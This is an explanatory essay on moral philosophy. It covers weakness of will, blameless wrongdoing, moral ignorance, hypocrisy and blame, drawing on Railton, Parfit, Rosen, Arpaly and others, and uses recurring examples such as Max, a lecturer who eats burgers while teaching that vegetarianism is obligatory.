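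*The Complexities of Morality*, a review of the book in First Things, objects that the test is too weak to be much use, since no moral teacher has ever admitted that his ideal seemed impossible for everyone. It also points out that Christianity seems to fail the test by design, because Christians are told to be perfect and also told that nobody is.

How much the test rules out depends on who must be able to live by the theory. Max's lecture passes easily, since there are plenty of vegetarians. Paul Farmer's life as a doctor in Haiti shows that at least one person could live that way, but not that most people could. If most people had to be able to live by a theory, the test would rule out much more, but we would then need an argument that morality can't require what only a few people manage.

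### A standard and a way of deciding

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) agrees that something is wrong with people like Smith. His own example is John, a devoted husband who explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so, and that he knows his wife Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt to hear this.

Railton thinks that John's mistake is to use consequentialism as a way of making decisions. He separates two views:

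- **Objective consequentialism** is a standard of rightness. The right act is whichever available act would in fact do the most good.
- **Subjective consequentialism** is a way of deciding. Whenever people have a choice, they should try to work out which act would do the most good, and then do it.

Someone can accept the standard without deciding in this way. Railton gives the analogy of a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to concentrate on the game itself, and he starts to win. He still wants to win, and he would go back to his old attitude if the new one made him lose, but he no longer thinks about winning during a rally.

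Juan, the better of the two husbands in Railton's example, does things for his wife Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. He would change his life if he thought he couldn't defend it morally, but he doesn't consult his moral theory each time he does something for Linda.

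A consequentialist can therefore tell Smith to stop calculating and become a better friend. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that the conditions people place on a relationship are a problem as well as their motives. Juan's commitment to his marriage depends on its doing enough good, and Linda might mind this condition even if he never thinks about it. Railton points out that most commitments have conditions. A woman can love her husband and still be prepared to leave him if he becomes cruel. But Juan's condition, unlike hers, could fail because of something outside the marriage, such as a famine on another continent.

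*The Alienation Objection* describes another reply, that a utilitarian's motivation can include concern for particular people. Wanting everyone to do well might just be wanting each person to do well for that person's own sake. Smith could then care about you and not merely about the total amount of happiness, though he would care just as much about the man in the next bed.

Railton accepts that his view will sometimes lead good people to do what they believe is wrong. Suppose Juan and Linda live in different cities and meet every other week. Linda sounds unhappy, so Juan makes an extra trip. He knows the fare would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's disappointment, if he had sent it to Oxfam to help dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Railton says Juan acts wrongly. But Juan would have sent the money only if he had been less devoted to Linda, and he might then have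 become cynical and done less good over his lifetime. So he ought to have a character that sometimes makes him do the wrong thing.

### Theories that tell people not to follow them

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks what would happen if everyone became a pure do-gooder, someone who always tries to produce the best outcome. People would seldom act on their love for particular people or their interest in their work, the sources of most happiness. They would also make self-serving mistakes. A man who wants his rival dead can easily persuade himself that the death would be for the best, so it is better if he is strongly averse to killing even when he thinks it would do good. Consequentialism would therefore imply that people should not be pure do-gooders.

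A moral theory might imply that people should believe a different theory. Consequentialism, for example, might imply that people should believe stealing is wrong in itself, and not only when it makes things worse, if they would then steal less. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe another theory. He argues that this wouldn't make it false, because whether a belief is true is a separate question from whether it is useful. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity unless people reason as Kant recommended. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, but this would not show that Kant was right.

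Bernard Williams objected that under such a theory, most people could end up like the natives of a colony whose governors keep the truth to themselves. Parfit agrees that nobody could welcome this. He also doubts that consequentialism would efface itself completely. If everyone forgot it, nobody would notice when the beliefs that replaced it started to do harm, so at least a few people should go on believing it.

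Parfit's main example is Clare, a consequentialist who can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She loves her child, so she helps him. She believes that this is wrong, and she could have done otherwise if she had wanted to. She defends herself as follows:

1. I acted wrongly because I love my child.
2. It would be wrong to make myself stop loving him, because that would make things worse on the whole.
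3. So I acted on a motive that I ought to keep, and although my act was wrong, I don't deserve blame for it.

Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. He argues that Clare can act wrongly out of love for her child even if she ought to keep that love, and he supports this with a story about blackmail. A criminal will kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. The man knows that the criminal will later use the film to threaten his career, and that he will then help with minor crimes to protect it. He ought to agree to the film, since otherwise his children will die, but he still acts wrongly when he later helps with a burglary to save his career. In a fuller version, the criminal will also kill the children if the man gives up his career, so he ought to remain vulnerable to the blackmail, but the burglary is still wrong.

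Clare helps her child out of love, as a parent who had never heard of consequentialism would, so her defence doesn't explain why she helps. But Parfit does explain the gap between belief and conduct that Stocker found suspicious. If Parfit is right, we should expect some gap even among consequentialists whose theory is true and whose motives are as good as human motives can be.

The defence excuses only people whose motives it would be wrong to lose. Max's fondness for burgers is not such a motive, because by the standards of his own lecture the world would be better if he preferred lentils.

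Nadia has a better case for keeping up the cello, because her love of music makes her and her friends happy. But Parfit points out that what she should do depends on what other people will do. If everyone gave up music to raise money, the world might be worse. Since hardly anyone will, and a great deal of suffering remains, it may well be better if Nadia does. This may seem unfair to her. Parfit discusses a collective version of consequentialism that asks people to do only what would be best if everyone did it. Under that version, someone as well off as Parfit might have to give away a quarter or half of their income, rather than nearly all of it. Nadia might keep some rehearsals, but she would still have to do much more than she does now.

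Clare also relies on a factual claim that is hard to check. Almost anyone could say that becoming a better person would do more harm than good. This is plausible when Clare says it about loving her child, but we might doubt it if Juan said it about flying to see Linda every weekend.

### Unwilling and unable

If Clare has the best possible motives, she will sometimes act wrongly, but it would also be wrong for her to change them. Her theory therefore seems to require the impossible, which would violate the principle that "ought" implies "can".

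Clare has two answers. First, she could have helped the stranger, because only her own motives prevented her. Second, the principle is most plausible when it is about blame, because it is hard to believe that someone could deserve blame whatever she did. Clare's theory doesn't imply that anyone could.

David Estlund relies on something like her first answer in his 2011 article *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*. Suppose Bill dumps his household rubbish at the side of the road. He says he has no duty to stop because he is too selfish to bring himself to. Nobody would accept this excuse. For Estlund, a person is able to do something if he would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up, and Bill would have no trouble taking his rubbish home.

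Estlund then imagines a queue of people behind Bill, each with the same excuse. If selfishness doesn't excuse Bill, it doesn't excuse anyone behind him either. The queue could grow to include the whole human race without the excuse ever becoming a good one. So even if human nature made everyone unwilling to do what a theory required, the theory could still be true.

Parfit reaches a similar conclusion about J. L. Mackie, who called act utilitarianism "the ethics of fantasy" because most people would seldom follow it even if they all accepted it. Mackie thought that people invent morality. If so, Parfit says, it makes sense to reject a morality that people won't follow, just as we would reject an unworkable tax. But if there are moral truths that we didn't invent, we can only hope that they suit us. Railton is more sympathetic to the worry and quotes William Frankena's remark that "morality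 is made for man, not man for morality".

The best reply to Estlund starts from his definition of ability. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological horror of red sweets because they remind him of blood. If he tried to eat one, he would succeed, but he can't make himself try. It seems wrong to say he is able to eat the sweets, so Estlund has to make an exception for people like him.

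Once he does, he has to explain why the exception doesn't cover some ordinary human motives. In a harder version of Clare's case, she can save either her child's life or the lives of several strangers. Parfit says that a parent's love can't switch off just because more lives are at stake elsewhere, and that Clare couldn't get rid of it in time. If no argument, bribe or threat could make her even try to leave her child, she seems to be in the same position as the man with the sweets. Estlund's queue doesn't answer this, because Clare's excuse is that the motive goes so deep in her, not that other parents feel the same way.

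This is a strong reply, but it covers few of the gaps people have. Bill would take his rubbish home if the council put up a camera and fined people £100. Max would probably eat the stew if someone offered him £20. Both are unwilling but plainly able. Even a parent who couldn't leave her child in danger could set up a monthly donation to help other people's children. Nadia can't quickly stop loving music, but she could skip Tuesday's rehearsal.

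Many people would also defend Clare by saying that a mother who saves her own child does nothing wrong, because love for one's children is good and morality makes room for it. That would be a reason to reject her theory, but not one that depends on what she is able to do. If people had an equally deep urge to humiliate strangers, few of us would conclude that acting on it was all right.

### Professor Procrastinate

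A person may be able to do what is best and yet be certain not to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith introduced the standard example in 1978. In the version that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986, a journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to do it and he has the time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, someone less suitable will write it. We can give the outcomes invented values:

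| What Procrastinate does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write the review | 0 |

Possibilists say a person ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to him. The best course is worth 10 and begins with accepting, so on their view Procrastinate ought to accept. Actualists say he should compare what would actually happen. Accepting would lead to a result worth 0 and declining to one worth 5, so he ought to decline.

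Possibilism implies, awkwardly, that Procrastinate should take a step that will lead to the worst result. Even if we change the 0 to minus 1,000, possibilists still have to say that he ought to accept. A friend who knew him well would surely tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replies that giving advice is itself an act, and that the friend should give whatever advice will work out best. Suppose that a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and that hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. We should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. Possibilists can also say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but that if he isn't going to write it, he ought to decline.

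Actualism seems to let people off too lightly. A conscientious colleague who got the same invitation would have a duty to accept it, whereas Procrastinate escapes that duty by being lazy. Simple versions of actualism also give him two duties he can't both fulfil. He ought to accept and write, because that is better than declining, but he also ought to decline, because that is better than accepting, since he wouldn't then write.

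Some philosophers avoid this result by counting only the options that a person can now make sure of. If nothing Procrastinate intends today would get the review written, accepting the review and writing it isn't among his present options, and he ought to decline. But suppose he could make himself finish it by giving a colleague £500 to keep if it is late. He could then secure the 10, so he ought to accept and hand over the money.

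In real life, he can't be certain what he will do. If his chance of writing the review is p, accepting has an expected value of 10p, which is more than 5 only if p is above one half. If he has finished two of his last ten reviews, this suggests he should decline. But it would be odd for him to treat his laziness as something he can predict but not change. He can take his record into account when he answers the journal and still admit that he ought to be the sort of person who could accept.

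So a predictable failure can affect which plans a person should start, even if it doesn't affect what would be best. This supports the new vegan who starts with a modest change because a strict diet wouldn't last. Max can't use this argument at the counter, because he will eat the stew if he orders it. Actualists and possibilists therefore agree that he should order it.

### Whether ethicists should live by their theories

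Philosophers themselves often don't live by philosophers' theories. Max Scheler, a German Catholic ethicist of the early twentieth century, behaved very badly and seems not to have been troubled by the contrast with what he taught. Daily Nous' *Immoral Moral Philosophers* quotes Schwitzgebel's attempt to make the best case for separating an ethicist's work from their life. On this view, ethicists "are supposed to be scholars, not saints", and we should judge their arguments as we judge a chemist's results, without asking how they live.

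Schwitzgebel adds that the separation may make ethicists better at their work. If he had to live by his conclusions, he would have a strong motive not to conclude that luxuries are wrong, because he would then have to give up his minivan and his children's college fund. Without that requirement, he can accept whatever conclusion the argument supports. He also repeats the defence that common sense may be a safer guide to life than a clever argument.

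These two reasons don't fit together well. If an ethicist distrusts his conclusions too much to risk a minivan on them, he should tell his students so, and Max doesn't. A philosopher with nothing at stake may also be less careful. Someone who stands to lose a college fund will look hard for a flaw in the argument. He may invent one, but he may also find a real one that everyone else has missed.

*Ethicists should look less ethical* suggests that we may be judging ethicists by the wrong standard. If research in ethics makes progress, ethicists should disagree with common opinion, and living by their discoveries will make them look less ethical to everyone else. This is a fair objection to surveys that only check whether ethicists do what most people approve of. But Schwitzgebel and Rust also compared professors' behaviour with the professors' own stated opinions, and found that ethicists were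 not clearly more consistent than other professors.

The case against separation is that living by a view provides evidence about it. Daily Nous suggests that the experience of following a moral principle is relevant to whether it is plausible, so philosophers who never follow theirs may lack something they need to know. If Max ate the stew for three months, he would find out how much he minded. He might stop thinking about burgers by the third week, or he might be hungry every afternoon and dread eating with his family. Either result would be useful to someone who teaches that the animal's suffering matters much more than a nicer lunch.

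He would learn nothing from the trial about how much the animal suffers. He might also misjudge the result, since people who have made a sacrifice like to think it was worth making. But he would know more than he does now about his own half of the comparison.

The Daily Nous post favors having philosophers set out the possible moral positions and what can be said for each, rather than defend answers. An ethicist who did this would have no theory to fail to live by. But Diane told her class that vegetarianism is not optional, and a student deciding what to eat still needs an answer.

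Trying to live by a theory is also a way to apply Flanagan's test. If ethicists who believed in giving away most of their income tried for years and nearly all gave up in misery, we would have some reason to think people like us can't live by the theory. Max's ten years of eating burgers are not evidence of this kind against vegetarianism, because he has never tried to be a vegetarian.

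## When is acting against one's moral belief blameworthy?

If the argument against eating meat is not flawed, perhaps Max is at fault. But acting against a moral belief can't be enough to make someone blameworthy, because Huckleberry Finn does it and most readers admire him.

Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they get close to the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty, because Miss Watson, who owns Jim, never did Huck any harm, and because Jim is now talking about stealing his own children from their owner. Huck decides to turn Jim in and immediately feels better. As he sets off in a canoe to do it, Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Then two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, and Huck tells them he is white.

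Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, sees Huck's choice about whether to turn Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's arguments are for turning Jim in, and he has only a feeling against it. He lies to protect Jim and thinks he did so because he was too weak to do right. Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their sympathies. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still let the doctor examine the child. But he also thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when he saw men die in the First World War and could no longer believe that it was sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Huck never considers revising his principles, and instead decides to give up on morality and do whatever is handiest.

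### Acting well against one's own judgment

Bennett's explanation seems to give Huck too little credit, since a passing feeling could have led him to do something terrible. Arpaly suggests in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"* that during the journey Huck has gradually noticed that Jim is a person like his other friends, and that this is partly why he can't betray Jim. Jim's humanity is also the reason it is right to protect him. So Huck acts for a good moral reason without knowing it is one, and Arpaly thinks he deserves esteem for it. He would deserve none if he had kept quiet only because the men frightened him.

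Arpaly also thinks acting against one's judgment can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of Emily, who is studying for a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever Emily reconsiders, she dismisses her growing sadness and restlessness and concludes she should carry on. But the subject doesn't suit her talents, and she has good reasons to leave. One day she quits on impulse, still believing she should stay. Arpaly says Emily's verdict is just one more belief, and quitting fits better with everything else she believes and wants.

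Critics reply that Emily still reasoned badly, because she worked out what she had most reason to do and then ignored the answer, which is a defect even if the answer was wrong. Davidson calls weak-willed people irrational for a similar reason. But Arpaly can accept that there is some defect. In a passage that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes, she says that following a bad judgment may make a person significantly irrational, while acting against it would make her "only trivially so". Emily would have made a much bigger mistake by spending four more years in the laboratory. And a defect in reasoning need not be a moral fault, so Huck can be slightly irrational and still admirable.

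Max can use this defence only if he is responding to a good reason that his lecture left out, but as far as anyone can tell, he is responding to the smell of food on the grill.

### When the belief is uncertain

Huck may not have been sure that he ought to turn Jim in. Holton points out in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that when Twain read the scene to audiences in the 1890s, he revised it so that Huck says as he paddles away that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If Huck was unsure, then he breaks his resolution to turn Jim in when he lies to the men, but he isn't akratic, because he isn't acting against a judgment about what he ought to do.

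Holton also doubts that someone could keep treating a friend as an equal without suspecting there was something good about it. Arpaly replies that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant. She gives another example, Ted, who believes, because of his upbringing, that buying alcohol is wrong. He buys a drink for a friend in crisis because it will cheer her up and help her talk. He feels guilty, but he has done a kind thing for a kind reason.

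A person who is unsure may not be weak-willed but can still be reckless. A hunter who thinks there is a one in five chance that a child is moving in the bushes doesn't believe a child is there, but he would be to blame for shooting. Alexander Guerrero argued in 2007 that acting despite moral doubts can be blameworthy in the same way. He held that someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a creature matters morally is blameworthy for killing it, or having it killed, unless she thinks something important requires it. On this view, being only 20% convinced by the argument against his lunch would not excuse Max for eating it.

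Elizabeth Harman thinks that such doubts are irrelevant, and that what people ought to do depends on what is actually wrong. One advantage of her view is that people don't have to act on every bad argument they can't quite dismiss. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that contraception is murder does nothing wrong by using it, if it isn't murder. But when caution takes almost no effort, as at a counter that also serves stew, ignoring a serious doubt suggests that a person doesn't much care whether he is doing harm.

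### The argument that all blame begins with weakness

Huck does right while believing it is wrong. Many more people do wrong while believing it is all right, and Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that we should usually excuse them. Biebel (2023), in *Reasonable standards and exculpating moral ignorance*, describes a doctor who only glances at a patient's chart, misses a note about an allergy and prescribes penicillin. The patient nearly dies. Rosen's argument applies to her as follows:

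1. The doctor didn't know that penicillin was dangerous for this patient, so she is to blame for prescribing it only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. She is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for something earlier, such as not reading the chart properly.
3. If she knew that she ought to read it properly and didn't, she is to blame for that.
4. If she honestly thought a glance was enough, we have to ask whether she is to blame for thinking so, and the argument starts again.
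5. So if she is to blame for anything, there must have been a point at which she knowingly did wrong.

Rosen thinks the same argument covers moral ignorance. He also sets a high standard for knowingly doing wrong, which requires a person to know both that the act is wrong and that, all things considered, he should not do it (quoted in Hartford 2020, *Complex Akrasia and Blameworthiness*). On this view, all blame for bad actions originates in akrasia. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, notes that Zimmerman made a similar argument in 1997.

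The argument appeals to fairness. Blame is a burden, and it seems unfair to impose it on someone who, as far as she could tell, had no reason to act differently. But the conclusion excuses a great many people. FitzPatrick's example is Mr Potter, a businessman who ruins poor families and regards this as aggressive but permissible. The argument implies that he isn't to blame if he came to that opinion without ever knowingly doing wrong.

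Rosen also distinguishes the akratic person from the "ordinary moral weakling", who persuades himself when the time comes that the act is acceptable. Only the akratic person knowingly does wrong, and an observer usually can't tell the two apart. Rosen concludes that we are seldom in a position to blame anyone with confidence. Psychological research gives little reason to reject this conclusion, because psychologists don't know how often people still hold their moral judgments at the moment of choice.

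Rosen's standard could even excuse someone who knows that eating meat is morally wrong but sincerely and mistakenly thinks he should eat it, all things considered. Most people would expect that attitude to make him more blameworthy.

### Blame for not caring enough

Arpaly and Harman think we blame people for caring too little about what matters morally. Potter deserves blame because he hardly cares about the families' suffering, whatever he believes about business ethics. Harman argues that a false moral belief can itself be blameworthy even if the person wasn't careless in forming it, because believing that it is fine to ruin people can be a way of not caring about them.

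Arpaly allows that some moral mistakes are honest. Kant and many of his contemporaries thought masturbation was seriously wrong, and most people who believed this had been taught it and never heard anyone doubt it. Adults treated children cruelly because of this belief. Arpaly uses cases like Huck's to argue that even honest moral ignorance doesn't excuse. Factual ignorance removes both blame and credit. If you give someone poison and honestly think it is vitamins, you aren't to blame, and if you give them vitamins and think they are poison, you get no credit. If moral ignorance worked the same way, Huck would get no credit for protecting Jim, because he doesn't know that it is right. But he does deserve credit, so moral ignorance must work differently.

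Zimmerman accepts that Huck is to blame because he freely did what he thought was wrong, a conclusion most people would find even harder to believe. Rosen's supporters could instead say that moral ignorance removes blame but not credit. They would then have to explain why moral ignorance differs from factual ignorance, even though they began by treating the two alike.

Arpaly thinks a mistake about the facts excuses someone only if they would still have made it had they cared about the right things. She imagines a mother who discourages her daughter from studying because a respected doctor has told her that study would damage the girl's health. The mother is wrong, but she is trying to protect her child. By contrast, Arpaly recalls a man who said he didn't believe catcalls upset women, since no study had shown it. If he had cared how women felt, he would have noticed without a study that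 catcalls upset them.

Rosen has since moved towards this view. Hartford reports that in 2014 Rosen considered people who knowingly do something terrible under threat of death. Rosen thinks they may be blameless, because giving in to such a threat need not show a lack of good will. So blame depends on what a person would suffer for doing right, as well as on what they know.

Biebel takes a position between Rosen's and Arpaly's. He thinks moral ignorance can excuse people, but not if it results from failing to think or look for evidence as carefully as we could reasonably expect. This standard can't require extraordinary insight or excuse obvious mistakes. It also depends on a person's circumstances. Someone with a modern education has no excuse for believing that the earth is flat, but someone born 2,500 years ago may have had one.

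He tests this on Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, whose father is a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father and, as an adult, has people tortured on a whim. Wolf expected readers to agree that JoJo wasn't responsible. When David Faraci and David Shoemaker asked people to rate his blameworthiness from 1 to 7, the average was about 5, compared with about 6 for the father, who had no such upbringing. Biebel's explanation is that people assume JoJo could have realised that torture is wrong but would have found it harder than most. Arpaly's view also explains why people blame JoJo, since he doesn't care about his victims, but it doesn't so easily explain why they blame him less than his father. A survey of opinions can't show how much blame JoJo deserves.

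We are also lenient towards people who do what everyone else does. Arpaly imagines a vegan named Vera who has many friends who eat meat. Vera thinks most of them know they shouldn't, but she isn't angry with them. Arpaly suggests that we often judge people by comparison with whoever might have been in their place, or that we find it hard to be angry about things we fully expect. If the second explanation is the right one, Vera's friends may deserve more blame than they get. The same could be true of Max, who eats in a cafeteria full of people ordering burgers.

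### Weakness and compulsion

Rosen's view requires that weak-willed people could have acted differently. Gary Watson questioned in 1977 whether they could. Suppose a woman takes a drink although she judges that she shouldn't. If she decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, she seems to have changed her mind about what was best. If she tried to resist but underestimated how hard it would be, she made a mistake, which is a different fault from weakness. The only explanation left seems to be that she couldn't resist. But then her drinking looks like compulsion, and we don't normally blame people for what they are compelled to do. If this is right, the people Rosen thinks we may blame couldn't have acted differently.

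Watson answers that a weak person gives in to desires that someone with ordinary self-control would have resisted, while a compulsive person has desires that even someone with ordinary self-control couldn't resist. If the woman is to blame, it is for not developing the self-control we expect of everyone. This moves the blame from tonight's drink to the years before it, and she may have had little control over those years.

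Michael Smith and others reply that people can have an ability and fail to use it. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" when a quizmaster asks her, even though she could have given the right answer. Smith would judge whether the drinker could have resisted by considering a range of similar situations. If a ringing phone or a few more seconds of thought about the morning would have led her to put the glass down, she probably had the ability to resist and didn't use it. If she would have drunk in nearly all of these situations, she was probably compelled.

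A sceptic may object that the phone didn't ring, so this shows only what she could have done if it had. But we judge other abilities in the same way. A driver who brakes at almost every red light was able to brake at the one he missed, even if we can't say why he missed it.

The test gives no sharp boundary, and addiction is often a borderline case. Edmund Henden points out that many addicts put enough effort into stopping to succeed at most other tasks. Another sign of compulsion, which Watson noticed, is that people often act only to get rid of a desire, not to enjoy satisfying it. Max shows neither sign, since he enjoys his burgers and has never tried to stop eating them.

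### Honest weakness and making excuses

Alison McIntyre objects to the view that acting against one's judgment is always a serious failure of rationality, because it gives people a perverse incentive to make excuses. Suppose two people break the same resolution. One still thinks she should have kept it, while the other decides at the last minute that it wasn't such a good idea. On the view McIntyre rejects, only the first is guilty of this failure, and the second escapes it by changing her mind. McIntyre thinks that both have failed to manage themselves as they planned, but that the first, who is honest, has usually done better. She writes that staying clear about the reasons not to give in "can constitute a modest accomplishment" when someone badly wants to.

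Hartford makes a similar comparison about blame. Cyrus thinks eating meat is wrong and has tried several times to give it up, but at his aunt's house he gives in and eats some beef stew, knowing that he shouldn't. Maxine has heard the same arguments against eating meat and thinks they are silly, unaware that she dismisses them because she doesn't want to change. When she eats the stew, she worries only about the carbohydrates in the potatoes. Rosen would have to say that Cyrus may be to blame and Maxine is not, unless she once knowingly did wrong in forming her opinion. Hartford finds it more plausible that Cyrus is less to blame, because he at least recognises what he is doing to the animals.

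She then imagines that Cyrus gradually persuades himself that one person's meals make no difference, and feels better and better about eating meat. On Rosen's view, he would become blameless as soon as he believed his own excuse, which is hard to accept. Aristotle's view that incontinence is less bad than vice supports Hartford.

Knowing that an act is wrong can also make it worse. If Potter realised he was being ruthless and ruined the families anyway, he would seem callous, as Hartford agrees. Cyrus's knowledge counts in his favour because he regrets what he does and has repeatedly tried to stop. Diane knows just as well that eating her cheeseburger is wrong, but she says so cheerfully, and it is harder to see why her honesty should earn her much leniency.

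### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

Cyrus isn't a hypocrite, because he seriously tries to meet his standard and doesn't pretend that he has met it. A colleague who campaigned for a vegetarian cafeteria while secretly eating burgers in his office would be a hypocrite. Peck (2025), in *Knowing Better, Doing Worse*, discusses a more calculating type of hypocrite, who blames others for breaking rules she doesn't herself believe in. Peck thinks weak-willed people often provoke the same contempt as hypocrites, partly because both make their own moral claims less credible.

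If the colleague scolds Priya for ordering a burger, she may reply that he is in no position to talk. She is denying that he has the standing to blame her, meaning the right to reproach her, though she can accept that ordering the burger was wrong.

R. Jay Wallace explains this by appealing to equality. The colleague exposes Priya to blame, which nobody likes, while protecting himself from it, as though his feelings mattered more than hers. Patrick Todd thinks that hypocrites lack standing because they aren't really committed to the values they appeal to. The two explanations give different results for Diane. If she blames herself as much as she blames her students, she treats everyone equally, but her cheerful lunches suggest that she isn't very committed. Cyrus seems to keep his standing on both accounts, provided he is as hard on himself as on others.

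Macalester Bell denies that hypocrites lose their standing, since a hypocrite's criticism may be correct and may help the person who hears it. Bell's argument is convincing about criticism in general. Even the secretive colleague can point out a good argument against eating meat, and Priya should consider it. Bell's argument is less convincing about resentment, which the colleague is not entitled to direct at Priya while he excuses himself.

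*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* examined whether people who condemn others for things they do themselves are less willing to make an effort for strangers. Its 61 participants could earn more by giving a stranger electric shocks. Participants scored high for hypocritical blame if they severely condemned choices they were likely to make themselves.

Participants then repeatedly chose between resting for a small reward and squeezing a handle at between 30% and 70% of their maximum strength for a larger one. The reward went to the participant on half of the trials and to an anonymous stranger on the other half.

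People with higher scores for hypocritical blame were less willing to work for the stranger, but about as willing as anyone else to work for themselves. The difference was clearest when the effort was small and the reward was large. Even when they chose to work for the stranger, they squeezed less hard. Participants overall still earned the reward in about 97% of attempts for the stranger and 98% of attempts for themselves.

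An earlier analysis found that people with higher scores also felt more conflict and guilt when choosing whether to harm the stranger. The researchers therefore suggest that many of them sincerely hold their standards but find them too hard to live up to, which would make them more like Cyrus than like the secretive colleague. The experiment didn't require participants to pretend to be better than they were, so it didn't measure hypocrisy in the full sense.

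People who scored higher on hypocritical blame still worked less for others after the researchers adjusted for how much participants had cared about shocking the stranger, so selfishness alone may not explain the link. But the study had 61 participants and didn't try to change anyone's motivation, so it can't show that reluctance to make an effort causes hypocritical blame.

### Four versions of Max

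These arguments suggest four questions about Max. Could he have done otherwise? Did he know he was doing wrong, or should he have known? How much would he have had to give up to do right? And what does his choice show about what he cares about?

| Max | Control | Knowledge | Cost of the stew | Concern for the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | He could have resisted | He knows the burger is wrong | A less tasty lunch | Some, if he regrets it and tries to change |
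| Self-deceived | He could have checked his excuse | He should know | The same | Enough to want an excuse |
| Indifferent | He isn't even tempted to resist | He knows and doesn't mind | The same | Very little |
| Mistaken | He could have resisted | He thinks it is wrong, but it isn't | The same | It depends on his mistake |

The cost is the same for all four and excuses none of them. It would be different if the stew made him ill.

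Weak Max is to blame on every account, provided Watson's worry can be answered. He deserves less blame if he is sorry and is trying to change, for example by eating where there is no grill. If he had regretted his behavior for ten years without trying to change, he would deserve little leniency.

Rosen would excuse self-deceived Max unless he had knowingly avoided the truth at some point, perhaps by turning off a film about slaughterhouses. By Biebel's stricter standard, we can reasonably expect Max to see through his own excuse at lunch, because he would refute it if a student offered it in class.

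Indifferent Max seems the most blameworthy. He understands what happens to the animal, could easily avoid contributing to it, and doesn't care. Rosen holds that all blame begins with weakness of will, so he may have to excuse Max if Max also thinks that eating the burger is the right choice on balance. That is a good reason to doubt Rosen's view.

In the last case, eating meat is permissible and Max is mistaken in thinking it wrong. Zimmerman would still blame him for choosing to do what he believed was wrong. Others would say that he can't be to blame for the meal if there was nothing wrong with it, but his choice may still show a lack of concern. If he is mistaken about the facts, because this animal lived well and died painlessly, he was still willing to buy meat that he thought came from an animal that had suffered, so he cares as little as indifferent Max does. If he has the facts right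 but exaggerates what people owe to animals, ignoring his belief need not show a lack of concern for anything that matters. He still wouldn't deserve the credit given to Huck, who protected Jim because he saw him as a person, since Max acted only on a desire for meat.
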